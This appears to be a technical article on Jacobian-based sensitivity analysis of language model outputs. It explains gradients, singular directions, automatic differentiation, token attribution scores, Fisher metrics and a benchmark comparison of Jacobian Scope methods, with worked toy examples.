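# Jacobian-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Language Model Outputs

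## What does it mean to measure how an answer depends on its input?

Jacobian-based sensitivity analysis studies how a language model's output depends on its input. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is, using numbers set by training on large amounts of text. The computation consists of additions, multiplications and a handful of mostly smooth functions, so we can differentiate the output with respect to the input. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives.

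Suppose a model screens loan applications and answers "no". The applicant would like to know whether the answer depended on income, on a first name, or on the order in which the form listed its fields. Derivatives take little compute to calculate, but they give only a partial answer. They describe the effect of very small changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model, while editing a prompt changes whole words. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this mismatch.

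### From text to next-token probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the examples of "dreaming", split into "dream" and "ing", and "carefully", split into "care", "ful" and "ly". Each token has an integer ID that identifies one row of a large table. That row is a list of numbers learned in training, called the token's embedding. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) describes the table for a small model of the LLaMA-7B class as having about 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. He estimates 100,000 to 200,000 tokens with 16,000 to 20,000 numbers each for the leading systems of 2025, whose makers don't disclose the details.

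Token IDs are arbitrary labels, and no token lies between 5,000 and 5,001. Sensitivity analysis usually starts at the embedding because that is the first place in the computation where a small change to the input is meaningful.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as adding something to a running vector at every position: one part of the layer (attention) brings in information from earlier positions, and another (the feed-forward block) transforms each position on its own. The vectors between layers are the hidden states. At the last position of the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state $y$ by a matrix $W$ and obtains one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary: $z = Wy$. The softmax function turns these scores into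 probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model writes a longer reply one token at a time, appending each token to the text before running again. An answer is therefore simplest to study when it is a single token, such as "yes", "no" or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, only differences between logits are meaningful. A single number that represents the answer is called an answer score, and for a choice between two answers A and B, it makes sense to use their logit gap, $s = z_A - z_B$. If A and B are the only possible answers, the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a gap of 0 gives 0.5 and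 a gap of 1 gives 0.73. With a full vocabulary, other tokens also receive some of the probability, but the sign of $s$ still determines whether A or B ranks higher.

### Gradients, Jacobians and singular directions

If we concatenate all the embeddings of a prompt into one vector $x$, the answer score is a function $s(x)$, and its gradient $\nabla s$ is the vector of its partial derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which $s$ changes when one number in one embedding changes and the rest stay fixed.

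With several outputs there are several gradients. Stack them as rows and the result is the Jacobian, with entries $J_{ij} = \partial z_i / \partial x_j$. A row collects everything that influences one output; a column collects everything that one input number influences. For a small input change $\delta$,

$$z(x+\delta) = z(x) + J\delta + O(\|\delta\|^2)$$

The product $J\delta$ is the linear estimate of the output change. The last term is the error, and when the step $\delta$ is small enough, halving it cuts the error to about a quarter. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses this expansion to analyze eleven models of at most 4 billion parameters, with the log probability of the next token as the output.

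In a real model, these matrices are too big to read entry by entry. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) differentiates the final output vector of Llama 3.2 3B, whose embeddings have 3,072 numbers, with respect to the input. The result is one 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for each input token, each with over nine million entries. The full matrices take a lot of compute to produce, and many studies avoid doing so.

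The usual way to summarise the Jacobian $J$ is its singular value decomposition, $J = U\Sigma V^T$. Any matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ and a matching set of perpendicular output directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, such that a unit step along $v_i$ moves the output by $\sigma_i$ along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are called the input singular directions and the $\sigma_i$ the singular values. When the singular values are in decreasing order, $v_1$ is the direction of input change that moves the output most for its size.

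In trained models, the singular values tend to be very unequal. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) plots them for an averaged Jacobian that starts from the hidden states at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They fall off quickly, so the top "live" directions carry most of the effect and the remaining "quiet" ones carry little. There are still many live directions, since the paper's cut-offs keep between 768 and 1,792 of them.

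### A model with two input numbers

All of this fits into an example small enough to do by hand. Let the whole input be two numbers, and let there be two possible answers, A and B. At the current input the logits are 2 and 1, so the gap is 1 and A has probability 0.73. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the logit of A in the top row and the logit of B in the bottom one. Assume also that the model is exactly linear, so that the linear estimate has no error.

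The gradient of the gap is the top row minus the bottom row, which is $(2, 0)$. A step of −0.6 along the first coordinate should therefore change the gap by $2 \times (-0.6) = -1.2$, and it does:

| Step | Logit of A | Logit of B | Gap | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | A |
| −0.4 along the first coordinate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | A |
| −0.6 along the first coordinate | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.45 | B |
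| +5 along the second coordinate | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | A |

The second coordinate is a null direction for the answer. A step of any size along it changes both logits by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. Someone who differentiated only the logit of A would get the gradient $(3, 1)$ and wrongly conclude that the second coordinate affects the answer.

The singular directions can mislead in the same way. The singular values of this $J$ are 3.41 and 0.59, and the weaker direction is roughly $(-0.38, 0.92)$. A unit step along it moves the pair of logits by a distance of 0.59 and narrows the gap between them by 0.77. A unit step along the second coordinate moves the logits by 1.41 but leaves the gap unchanged. The direction that moves the logits least therefore changes the gap more than a direction that moves them over twice as far, so "sensitive" is meaningful only for a specified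 output.

Overall measures of size have a related weakness. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measures aggregate sensitivity by taking the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the Jacobian of the output probabilities with respect to the last hidden state. For the toy matrix, this norm is 3.46. It is a reasonable measure of how strongly the logits respond overall, but we can't tell from it that a whole coordinate is irrelevant to the answer.

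### Which token, which direction, which set of inputs

People who ask what an answer depends on may have any of three things in mind, and the answers come in different mathematical forms.

Finding which token matters requires one number per token, commonly the length of the part of the gradient that belongs to the token's embedding. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) interpret this number precisely. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of the last hidden state $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$, and let $v$ be a direction in the space of $y$ that represents the output of interest. Then $\|v^T J_t\|$ is the most that a tiny change to token $t$'s embedding can move the output along $v$, per unit of step. For the logit gap, $v$ is the row of $W$ for answer A minus the row for answer B. In one of their examples, on Llama 3.2 1B with an instruction-style prompt, the method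 traces the logit of "truthful" mainly to the word "deceive" in the prompt.

A token's sensitivity score, $\|\nabla s\|$, gives the largest first-order effect per unit change in its embedding, but not the direction of change that produces it. The gradient vector gives that direction. To first order, a change $\delta$ to the embedding moves the answer score $s$ by $\|\nabla s\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$, where $\nabla s$ is the gradient with respect to that embedding and $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $\nabla s$. Two replacements for the same word, equally far from it in embedding space, can therefore move the answer score in opposite directions, and a replacement at right angles to the gradient hardly moves it.

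We can also ask which inputs keep the answer the same. These inputs form a region. In the toy example, it is the half-plane of inputs reached by a step greater than −0.5 along the first coordinate and any step along the second. The region allows large changes along the sensitive direction. The step of −0.4 in the table keeps answer A, and a step of +5 along the first coordinate also keeps it while raising the gap to 11. Keeping the answer the same is therefore a much weaker condition than keeping the score the same. In a real model, the region's boundary is also curved, and a gradient at one point is not enough to determine its shape.

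The blog post *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* shows how much the three can differ. The author gave ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in blanks, the prompt "The animal that says bark is a ____". The author then computed the gradient that would move the model's prediction towards the one it gives when "neigh" replaces "bark", from dog towards horse. The three tokens with the longest gradients included "says" and "animal" but not "bark", the word a person would change. The gradients also did not clearly point towards "neigh".

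An optimiser then adjusted all the embeddings in small steps. The model's prediction soon changed from dog to horse, matching its prediction for "neigh". After 500 steps, the embedding of "bark" had moved about 0.8, compared with a distance of about 2.5 from "bark" to "neigh", and it was still closer to "bark" than to any other token. The direction of its movement had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction towards "neigh".

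The same procedure also worked from 64 sequences of randomly chosen embeddings, and on Llama 3.2 1B, though there the small movements sometimes changed which real token was nearest. The author conjectures that the inputs that produce a given prediction form a vast connected set that passes close to every point in the input space. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, and the author admits that the bark prompt is contrived. Still, the results make it hard to believe that most of the inputs that share an answer are sentences.

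### A small step and a real edit

The derivative at a point describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input around that point. Text edits make larger changes. Replacing "bark" with "neigh" moves the embedding a distance of 2.5, and no point between the two embeddings corresponds to text. Deleting a word is even less like a small step because it shortens the sequence. Ferrando and colleagues treat such interventions as a separate family of methods, in which one removes token $i$, runs the model again and records the difference in the probability of the answer.

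The slope and the measured effect of an edit can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a model has a logit gap of 6, so the probability of A is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025 per unit of gap. If an edit lowers the gap by 8, the linear estimate puts the probability at about 0.98, but the true value is 0.12. The estimate fails because the probability curve is nearly flat at a gap of 6 and steepens as the gap approaches zero. This is another reason to use the gap rather than the probability as the answer score, although the gap is itself a nonlinear function of the embeddings. Golden's comparisons show this nonlinearity in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, where multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input embeddings failed to reproduce the output. Only experiments can show how large the linear estimate's error is for actual word changes.

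The method came to language from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiated an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. They drew the sizes of the derivatives as a picture, which they called a saliency map, and expected the bright pixels, where the least change would affect the score most, to lie on the object. They credited a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues (2010). When generating typical images of a class, they preferred raw scores to softmax probabilities, because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of rival classes fall. For a choice between two answers, the fall in the rival's score is half of what one wants to measure, which is why one uses the gap between the two scores.

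Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to words by taking derivatives with respect to embeddings of 60 numbers. Their models were three small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, trained to judge sentiment. On "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest derivatives at "hate". On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had large derivatives only in the second clause, yet it classed the sentence as very negative. It classed "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so the words with small derivatives had made the full sentence's classification negative.

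## How is the sensitivity of an answer computed?

Automatic differentiation computes all the derivatives in the gradient together, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and takes no more computation than a few runs of the model. One could also estimate the gradient by changing each number in the prompt's embeddings slightly and rerunning the model, but for a 100-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, that would take 307,200 extra runs, one for each number.

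### Forward and backward passes

A model's computation is a long chain of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, whose derivatives are known. The chain rule combines these derivatives into derivatives of the whole computation. Software can apply the rule forwards from the inputs or backwards from the outputs, and each order gives a different product with the Jacobian $J$.

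Forward mode computes each intermediate value together with the rate at which it changes as the input moves in a chosen direction $\delta$. The rates at the outputs form the Jacobian-vector product, $J\delta$, so one forward pass gives the effect of one input direction on all the outputs.

Reverse mode first runs the model as usual and stores the intermediate values. It then works backward from a weighted sum of the outputs, $v^Tz$, where $v$ holds a chosen weight for each output, and computes how fast this sum changes with each intermediate value. The result at the embeddings is the vector-Jacobian product, $v^TJ$. A single backward pass therefore gives the effect of every input number, across all tokens, on one weighted sum of the outputs.

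In the toy model with two inputs and two logits, the direction $\delta = (1, 0)$ gives $J\delta = (3, 1)$, so both logits rise, the first three times as fast as the second. The weights $v = (1, -1)$ give the first logit minus the second, and the gradient of this gap is $v^TJ = (2, 0)$. Stanford ASL's *Autodiff with JAX* also calls the map from $\delta$ to $J\delta$ the pushforward and the map from $v$ to $v^TJ$ the pullback.

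The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the full Jacobian of a function with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs takes about $nc$ times the work of one ordinary run if done in forward mode, and $mc$ times if done in reverse mode, where $c$ is below 6 and typically 2 or 3. An answer score is a single output, so $m = 1$ and one backward pass is enough however long the prompt is. The survey also timed gradient computations for a physics formula with 50 variables. Reverse mode took about twice as long as running the formula itself, forward mode nearly eight times as long, and changing each variable slightly and rerunning the formula almost 29 times as long.

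The drawback of reverse mode is its memory use. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that the backward pass needs a record of the forward pass's results, which grows with the length of the computation. For a single score, reverse mode is nearly always worth the extra memory, and JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, uses it for its standard gradient function. Liu and colleagues timed one backward pass at 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass, with the derivatives for the model's parameters switched off.

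Computing the full Jacobian of the last hidden state $y$ takes one backward pass for each component of $y$, or 3,072 passes for Llama 3.2 3B. Each pass fills in one row of every prompt token's matrix. Since $z = Wy$, multiplying these matrices by $W$ gives the Jacobian of the logits without further passes. For a 100-token prompt, the hidden-state matrices occupy about 3.8 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and most of that is not needed to study one answer.

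The full calculation is still feasible on a small sample. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last block of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, with 768 matrices per model from 96 prompts. It charts how the matrices vary using only the 100 largest singular values of each, because the rest may be noise.

### Finding sensitive directions without the matrix

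The top singular directions don't require the matrix at all. Take any input direction $w$, multiply it by $J$ in a forward pass, and multiply the result by $J^T$ in a backward pass. *JIVE* (2026), which uses the trick to make a generative model's samples more varied, writes out the effect in terms of the singular values $\sigma_i$ and the input singular directions $v_i$:

$$J^TJw = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \langle w, v_i\rangle v_i$$

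Each round multiplies the component of $w$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, $\sigma_i$. After $q$ rounds the total factor is $\sigma_i^{2q}$, so the direction with the largest singular value dominates. Rescaling $w$ to length one after each round prevents overflow. This procedure is called power iteration, and each round requires one Jacobian-vector product and one vector-Jacobian product.

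The toy model's top direction is $(0.92, 0.38)$. Starting from $(0, 1)$, which is 67.5 degrees away from it, one round gives $(0.89, 0.45)$, about 4 degrees off. A second round reduces the error to roughly a tenth of a degree. Convergence is fast because the squared singular values, 11.7 and 0.34, differ by a factor of 34, and it would be slow if the two singular values were nearly equal.

Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, prove a version of this for several directions at once. The error in the top $r$ directions shrinks like $(\sigma_{r+1}/\sigma_r)^{2q}$. In their image models, two rounds were enough where the singular values fell off sharply, but about 15 were needed where they were flat. One of their Jacobians, for a model that predicts a depth for every pixel, would have had about 10 billion entries. They used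 about 140 pairs of products to find the top 20 directions and estimate the share of the total sensitivity that those directions carried. This share was 96% for one depth model but 33% for an image-summary vector, so even an accurate search for the top few directions can miss most of the sensitivity.

The result is worth checking because the full matrix isn't available for comparison. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) estimates the top singular value with up to 10 rounds of iteration, then checks it for consistency. If $v_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are right, then $u_1 = Jv_1/\sigma_1$ is the matching output direction, and $J^Tu_1$ must have length $\sigma_1$. Over 1,100 test cases, that length was within 1.3% of the expected value. However, the check would also pass if the iteration had settled on a lower singular direction by mistake. Starting again from another random vector guards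 against that error.

An input singular direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and one way to interpret it is to find the tokens it most resembles. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but it uses a "detached" Jacobian, which treats the model's nonlinear factors as constants. The detached Jacobian's singular directions may differ from those of the ordinary Jacobian.

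### Scores for single tokens

Most applications reduce the gradient to one number per token. The three usual scores each describe a different kind of change to the token.

The gradient norm, $\|\nabla_{x_t} s\|$, is the largest rate at which $s$ can change as token $t$'s embedding $x_t$ moves in any direction, including directions that lead towards no real word.

Gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros. To first order, this replacement lowers the score by the dot product $x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} s$. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered the same estimate and named it attribution patching. One can also replace the embedding with another word's, and the estimate then uses the difference between the two embeddings.

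Two papers that both use "input times gradient" can reach opposite conclusions about the same word, because they may combine the entry-by-entry products of the embedding and gradient differently. Suppose a token's embedding is $(4, -1)$ and the gradient there is $(0.5, 2)$. The gradient norm is 2.06. The products are 2 and −2, so their sum is zero, and erasing the token should have no first-order effect. Liu and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of products, which ignores the cancellation and gives 2.83.

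Both scores use the slope at the actual input only, and the slope can be misleadingly flat. Suppose that the answer score rises by one per unit of a single input number until that number reaches 1, and then stays constant. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, yet the score would fall by 1 if the input were erased. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. With an all-zero baseline,

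$$\mathrm{IG}_t = x_t \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} s(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\alpha$ scales the whole prompt from nothing up to its actual values. In the flat example the average slope is 0.5, and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, as it should be. If one adds up the entries for all the tokens, the total equals $s(x) - s(0)$ exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrated gradients thus divides a real difference among the tokens, where gradient times input divides an estimate of it.

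For language models, the path of integration causes problems. Liu and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 points, which takes 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and plot the gradients along the path for one sentence. Near the zero end, the gradients are large and fall mostly on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of many models to direct attention to the start of the text regardless of its content. Further along, function words such as "and" often score highest. The normalisation step in each layer, which divides a vector by its size, probably contributes to the large gradients. If scaling the input down hardly changes the output of that step, the same small nudge has a larger relative effect, so the derivative increases.

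### Measuring the change in the whole distribution

An answer score requires someone to name the answer first. When several continuations would do equally well, as in translation, it makes more sense to measure how far the entire prediction moves. The standard measure is the KL divergence from the old probabilities $p$ to the new ones $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

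The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at the unchanged input, where its gradient is zero. A method that used only the first derivatives of the KL divergence would therefore give a sensitivity of zero for every part of the input.

The second-order term is easy to work out. Write $A(z) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so that $\log p_i = z_i - A(z)$. If a change of input moves the logits by $\varepsilon$, then substituting into the definition gives

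$$\mathrm{KL} = A(z+\varepsilon) - A(z) - \sum_i p_i\varepsilon_i$$

The derivative of $A$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, so the linear part of $A(z+\varepsilon) - A(z)$ cancels the last sum. The leading term that survives comes from the second derivatives of $A$, which form the Fisher matrix of the logits:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^T F \varepsilon, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T$$

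Expanding $\varepsilon^TF\varepsilon$ gives $\sum_i p_i\varepsilon_i^2 - (\sum_i p_i\varepsilon_i)^2$, which is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. The prediction therefore changes to the extent that the logits of likely tokens change by different amounts. As *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, $F$ sends the vector of all ones to zero, so raising every logit by the same amount does not change the prediction.

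Putting $\varepsilon = J\delta$ gives the effect of an input change:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T J^T F J\, \delta$$

The logits are a nonlinear function of the embeddings, so $\varepsilon$ also contains terms of order $\delta^2$. These terms don't affect the KL divergence to second order in $\delta$, because the divergence has no term linear in $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the hidden state, that $J^TFJ$ is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at the starting point. Computing this matrix requires only first derivatives of the network.

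In the toy model $p = (0.73, 0.27)$, and $J^TFJ$ has the single nonzero entry 0.786, in the top left corner. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate should give a KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 0.786 \times 0.01$, or about 0.004. The comparison with the exact values is as follows:

| Step | Gap after the step | Estimated KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 along the first coordinate | 1.2 | 0.0039 | 0.0038 |
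| −0.1 along the first coordinate | 0.8 | 0.0039 | 0.0041 |
| +0.6 along the first coordinate | 2.2 | 0.142 | 0.115 |
| −0.6 along the first coordinate | −0.2 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| any step along the second coordinate | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is the same for a step and its reverse, so it can't distinguish the step that flips the answer to B from the one that makes A more certain. It is too high in one case and too low in the other. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, neither the estimate nor the true value is an upper bound on the other once the change is no longer small.

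With only two possible answers, the new measure adds less than one might expect. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) shows that the matrix then reduces to

$$J^TFJ = p_A\,p_B\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^T$$

where $s$ is the logit gap. Within one prompt, ranking the tokens by the diagonal blocks of this matrix gives the same order as ranking them by the gradient of the gap. Across prompts, the factor $p_Ap_B$ makes a large difference. It is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so the same gradient counts for 80 times less when the model is nearly certain. That is correct as a statement about probabilities, but a comparison of confident and hesitant answers by this measure will mostly pick up the confidence.

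The matrix $J^TFJ$ is the pullback metric. Under this metric, an input change $\delta$ has length $\sqrt{\delta^TJ^TFJ\delta}$, which is the size of its effect on the prediction. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives the same object for changes to a hidden state. The metric is degenerate because some nonzero changes have length zero. Other measures of output size can also be used. With Euclidean distance between outputs, the matrix is $J^TJ$, as in the power iteration above. Bond and colleagues caution that such a metric is local and gives no information about two inputs that are far apart.

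Power iteration works here too, with a multiplication by $F$ between the forward and the backward pass. It finds the input direction that changes the whole prediction most for its size. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already found a way to do this without writing down the Fisher matrix. Since the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the input itself, the gradient's value a tiny distance away along a trial direction $d$ is proportional to $J^TFJd$. One ordinary backward pass therefore replaces a round of power iteration. They found that a single round from a random direction was enough to train image classifiers to be steady along the most sensitive direction.

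In their experiments on handwritten digits, training against random perturbations lowered the error rate from 1.11% to 0.84%, and training against perturbations in the sensitive direction lowered it to 0.64%. *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) uses the same iteration to find this direction for sentences.

### The three Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues define three token scores of the form $\|v^TJ_t\|$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the last hidden state $y$ with respect to token $t$. The scores differ only in the output direction $v$. One backward pass from the scalar $v^Ty$, with $v$ held fixed, gives one of these scores for every token in the prompt.

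Semantic Scope takes $v$ to be the row of $W$ for a chosen target token. Its score is the norm of the gradient of that token's logit, with no competing token's logit subtracted. The paper applies it to an example about political labels and to a detective story of about 50 tokens, where Llama 3.2 3B has to continue a sentence about the killer. The scores for the story link each suspect to a matching murder weapon.

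Fisher Scope does not need a target. It uses the Fisher matrix of the hidden state $y$, $W^T(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T)W$, which depends only on the last layer and the current prediction. The direction $v$ is the matrix's top eigenvector $u_1$, the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the prediction most. Each token's score measures how strongly it can move $y$ in that direction. When Llama 3.2 3B translates a line of Dante into English, the scores link the prediction "world" to "mondo". Where the Italian syntax has no English counterpart and the model's prediction is spread over several phrasings, the scores are spread over several Italian words.

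Keeping one direction discards information, and the paper measures how much. If one nudges a token's embedding by a small fixed distance in a random direction, the average KL divergence is proportional to

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \|u_i^T J_t\|^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the hidden-state Fisher matrix and $u_i$ its eigenvectors. On Llama 3.2 1B, the first eigenvalue makes up about 37% of the total on average, the first ten about 65%, and it takes around a thousand to approach all of it. So $u_1$ is far from a complete description of the sensitivity. It nevertheless ranks tokens almost as well as a longer list, since using 256 directions, at 256 times the number of backward passes, improved the test results only marginally.

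Temperature Scope measures each token's influence on the model's confidence. The vector $y$ can be written as its length times a unit vector, $y = \|y\|\hat y$. The logits are then $\|y\|\,W\hat y$, so increasing the length of $y$ without changing its direction scales up all differences between logits and sharpens the prediction. The paper shows that the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its spread, always falls as $\|y\|$ grows, unless all the logits are equal. Setting $v = \hat y$ gives each token's influence on $\|y\|$.

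The authors recommend this variant for sequences of numbers. When a Llama 3.2 model was given a series from a chaotic weather equation, its confidence depended most on earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. For a random walk, its confidence depended mainly on recent values, with occasional spikes in sensitivity where an old fluctuation happened to resemble the newest.

### Removing the high-scoring tokens

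The paper's benchmark tests are better evidence than examples like these, because readers can invent an explanation for whichever words a method highlights. The tests rank a prompt's tokens by each method, replace the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zeros, and measure how far the log probability of the correct next token falls. A weighted sum over the three fractions gives each method one score. A larger fall means the method found tokens the prediction depended on.

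The prompts were 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. IWSLT2017 provided German talks with English translations, and the model had to predict the last word of the translation. The six models came from three families and had 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the size of the fall, with standard errors of 0.01 or 0.02.

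| Model | Dataset | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Input times gradient | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IWSLT | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IWSLT | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
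| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | IWSLT | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | IWSLT | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B | IWSLT | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
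| Gemma 3 4B | LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | IWSLT | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

Liu and colleagues compare the best Scope with the best older method in each row, passage by passage. The best Scope, always Fisher or Temperature, performs significantly better in 10 of the 12 rows. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on IWSLT, the difference is 0.025, and its confidence interval includes zero. For Gemma 3 4B on IWSLT, integrated gradients performs better by 0.145.

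The ten wins are real but small, ranging from 0.029 to 0.162, or about 3% to 12% of the older method's score. In most rows, the older methods already do several times better than random choice. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it is between the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods, chosen on the same passages used to test the difference. Fisher Scope is the most dependable single choice, with a higher average than both older methods in 11 rows. Semantic Scope, the plain gradient norm, has a higher average than both in only six rows, none of them for Qwen models.

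Surprisingly, the methods without a target do best on a test that measures one target's probability. The authors' explanation is that the model's likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. Another possible explanation is that the target-specific methods in the table all differentiate a raw logit rather than the log probability that the test measures. Softmax cancels part of the logit's movement.

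It isn't settled why Fisher Scope loses in that row. The paper suggests the cause may be Gemma 3's mixture of local and global attention, but Fisher Scope wins on the same dataset with Gemma 3 1B, which is from the same family.

The choice of replacement may matter more. With a padding token's embedding in place of the zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 rows. On Gemma 3 4B and IWSLT, Temperature Scope went from the weakest of the five gradient methods to the strongest, scoring 0.48, while the better of the two older methods scored 0.43. On Gemma 3 1B and LAMBADA, all five methods scored between 0.80 and 0.81 and random choice scored 0.63, so the test could hardly separate the five.

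The ranking of the older methods isn't stable either. Integrated gradients does much worse than input times gradient on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B, but it appears to do better in the token-masking results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). A small removal test is therefore useful before choosing a score for a new model and task.

Both benchmarks also have the model predict only one token. A written reply needs a separate set of scores for each token the model generates, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate over those steps.

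## Which input changes leave the answer as it was?

In a model whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers each, a 20-token prompt has 40,960 input dimensions. An answer's score has one gradient, so moving the input in any of the 40,959 independent directions perpendicular to it leaves the score unchanged to first order. A random step typically has a component along the gradient of only about $1/\sqrt{40960}$ of its length, so it moves the score about 200 times less than an equally long step along the gradient.

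The number of null directions hardly changes if the whole next-token distribution has to stay fixed. All the logits depend only on the last hidden state, which has 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 independent input directions can affect the prediction to first order, and at least 38,912 cannot.

We can learn little about language from these figures until we know which flat directions lead to real sentences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about two million other token sequences differ from the prompt in exactly one token. These sequences are isolated points, and the direction from the prompt to any one of them is almost never exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Many of these directions are nearly perpendicular, but so are most random directions, and most of the sequences aren't sensible text.

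### Following a flat direction

A direction that is flat at the starting point may not stay flat. Suppose the score is $s = a^2 + b^2$ for two input numbers $a$ and $b$. At the starting point $(1, 0)$, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(2, 0)$, so the $b$ direction is flat. But a step of 1 in that direction doubles the score. The inputs with a score of 1 form a circle, and the line through the starting point in the flat direction touches the circle only at that point.

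One can stay near the circle by taking small steps and recomputing the flat direction after each one. Each step of length $h$ adds $h^2$ to the score, so covering a distance of 1 raises the score from 1 to 1.10 in ten steps, but only to 1.01 in a hundred.

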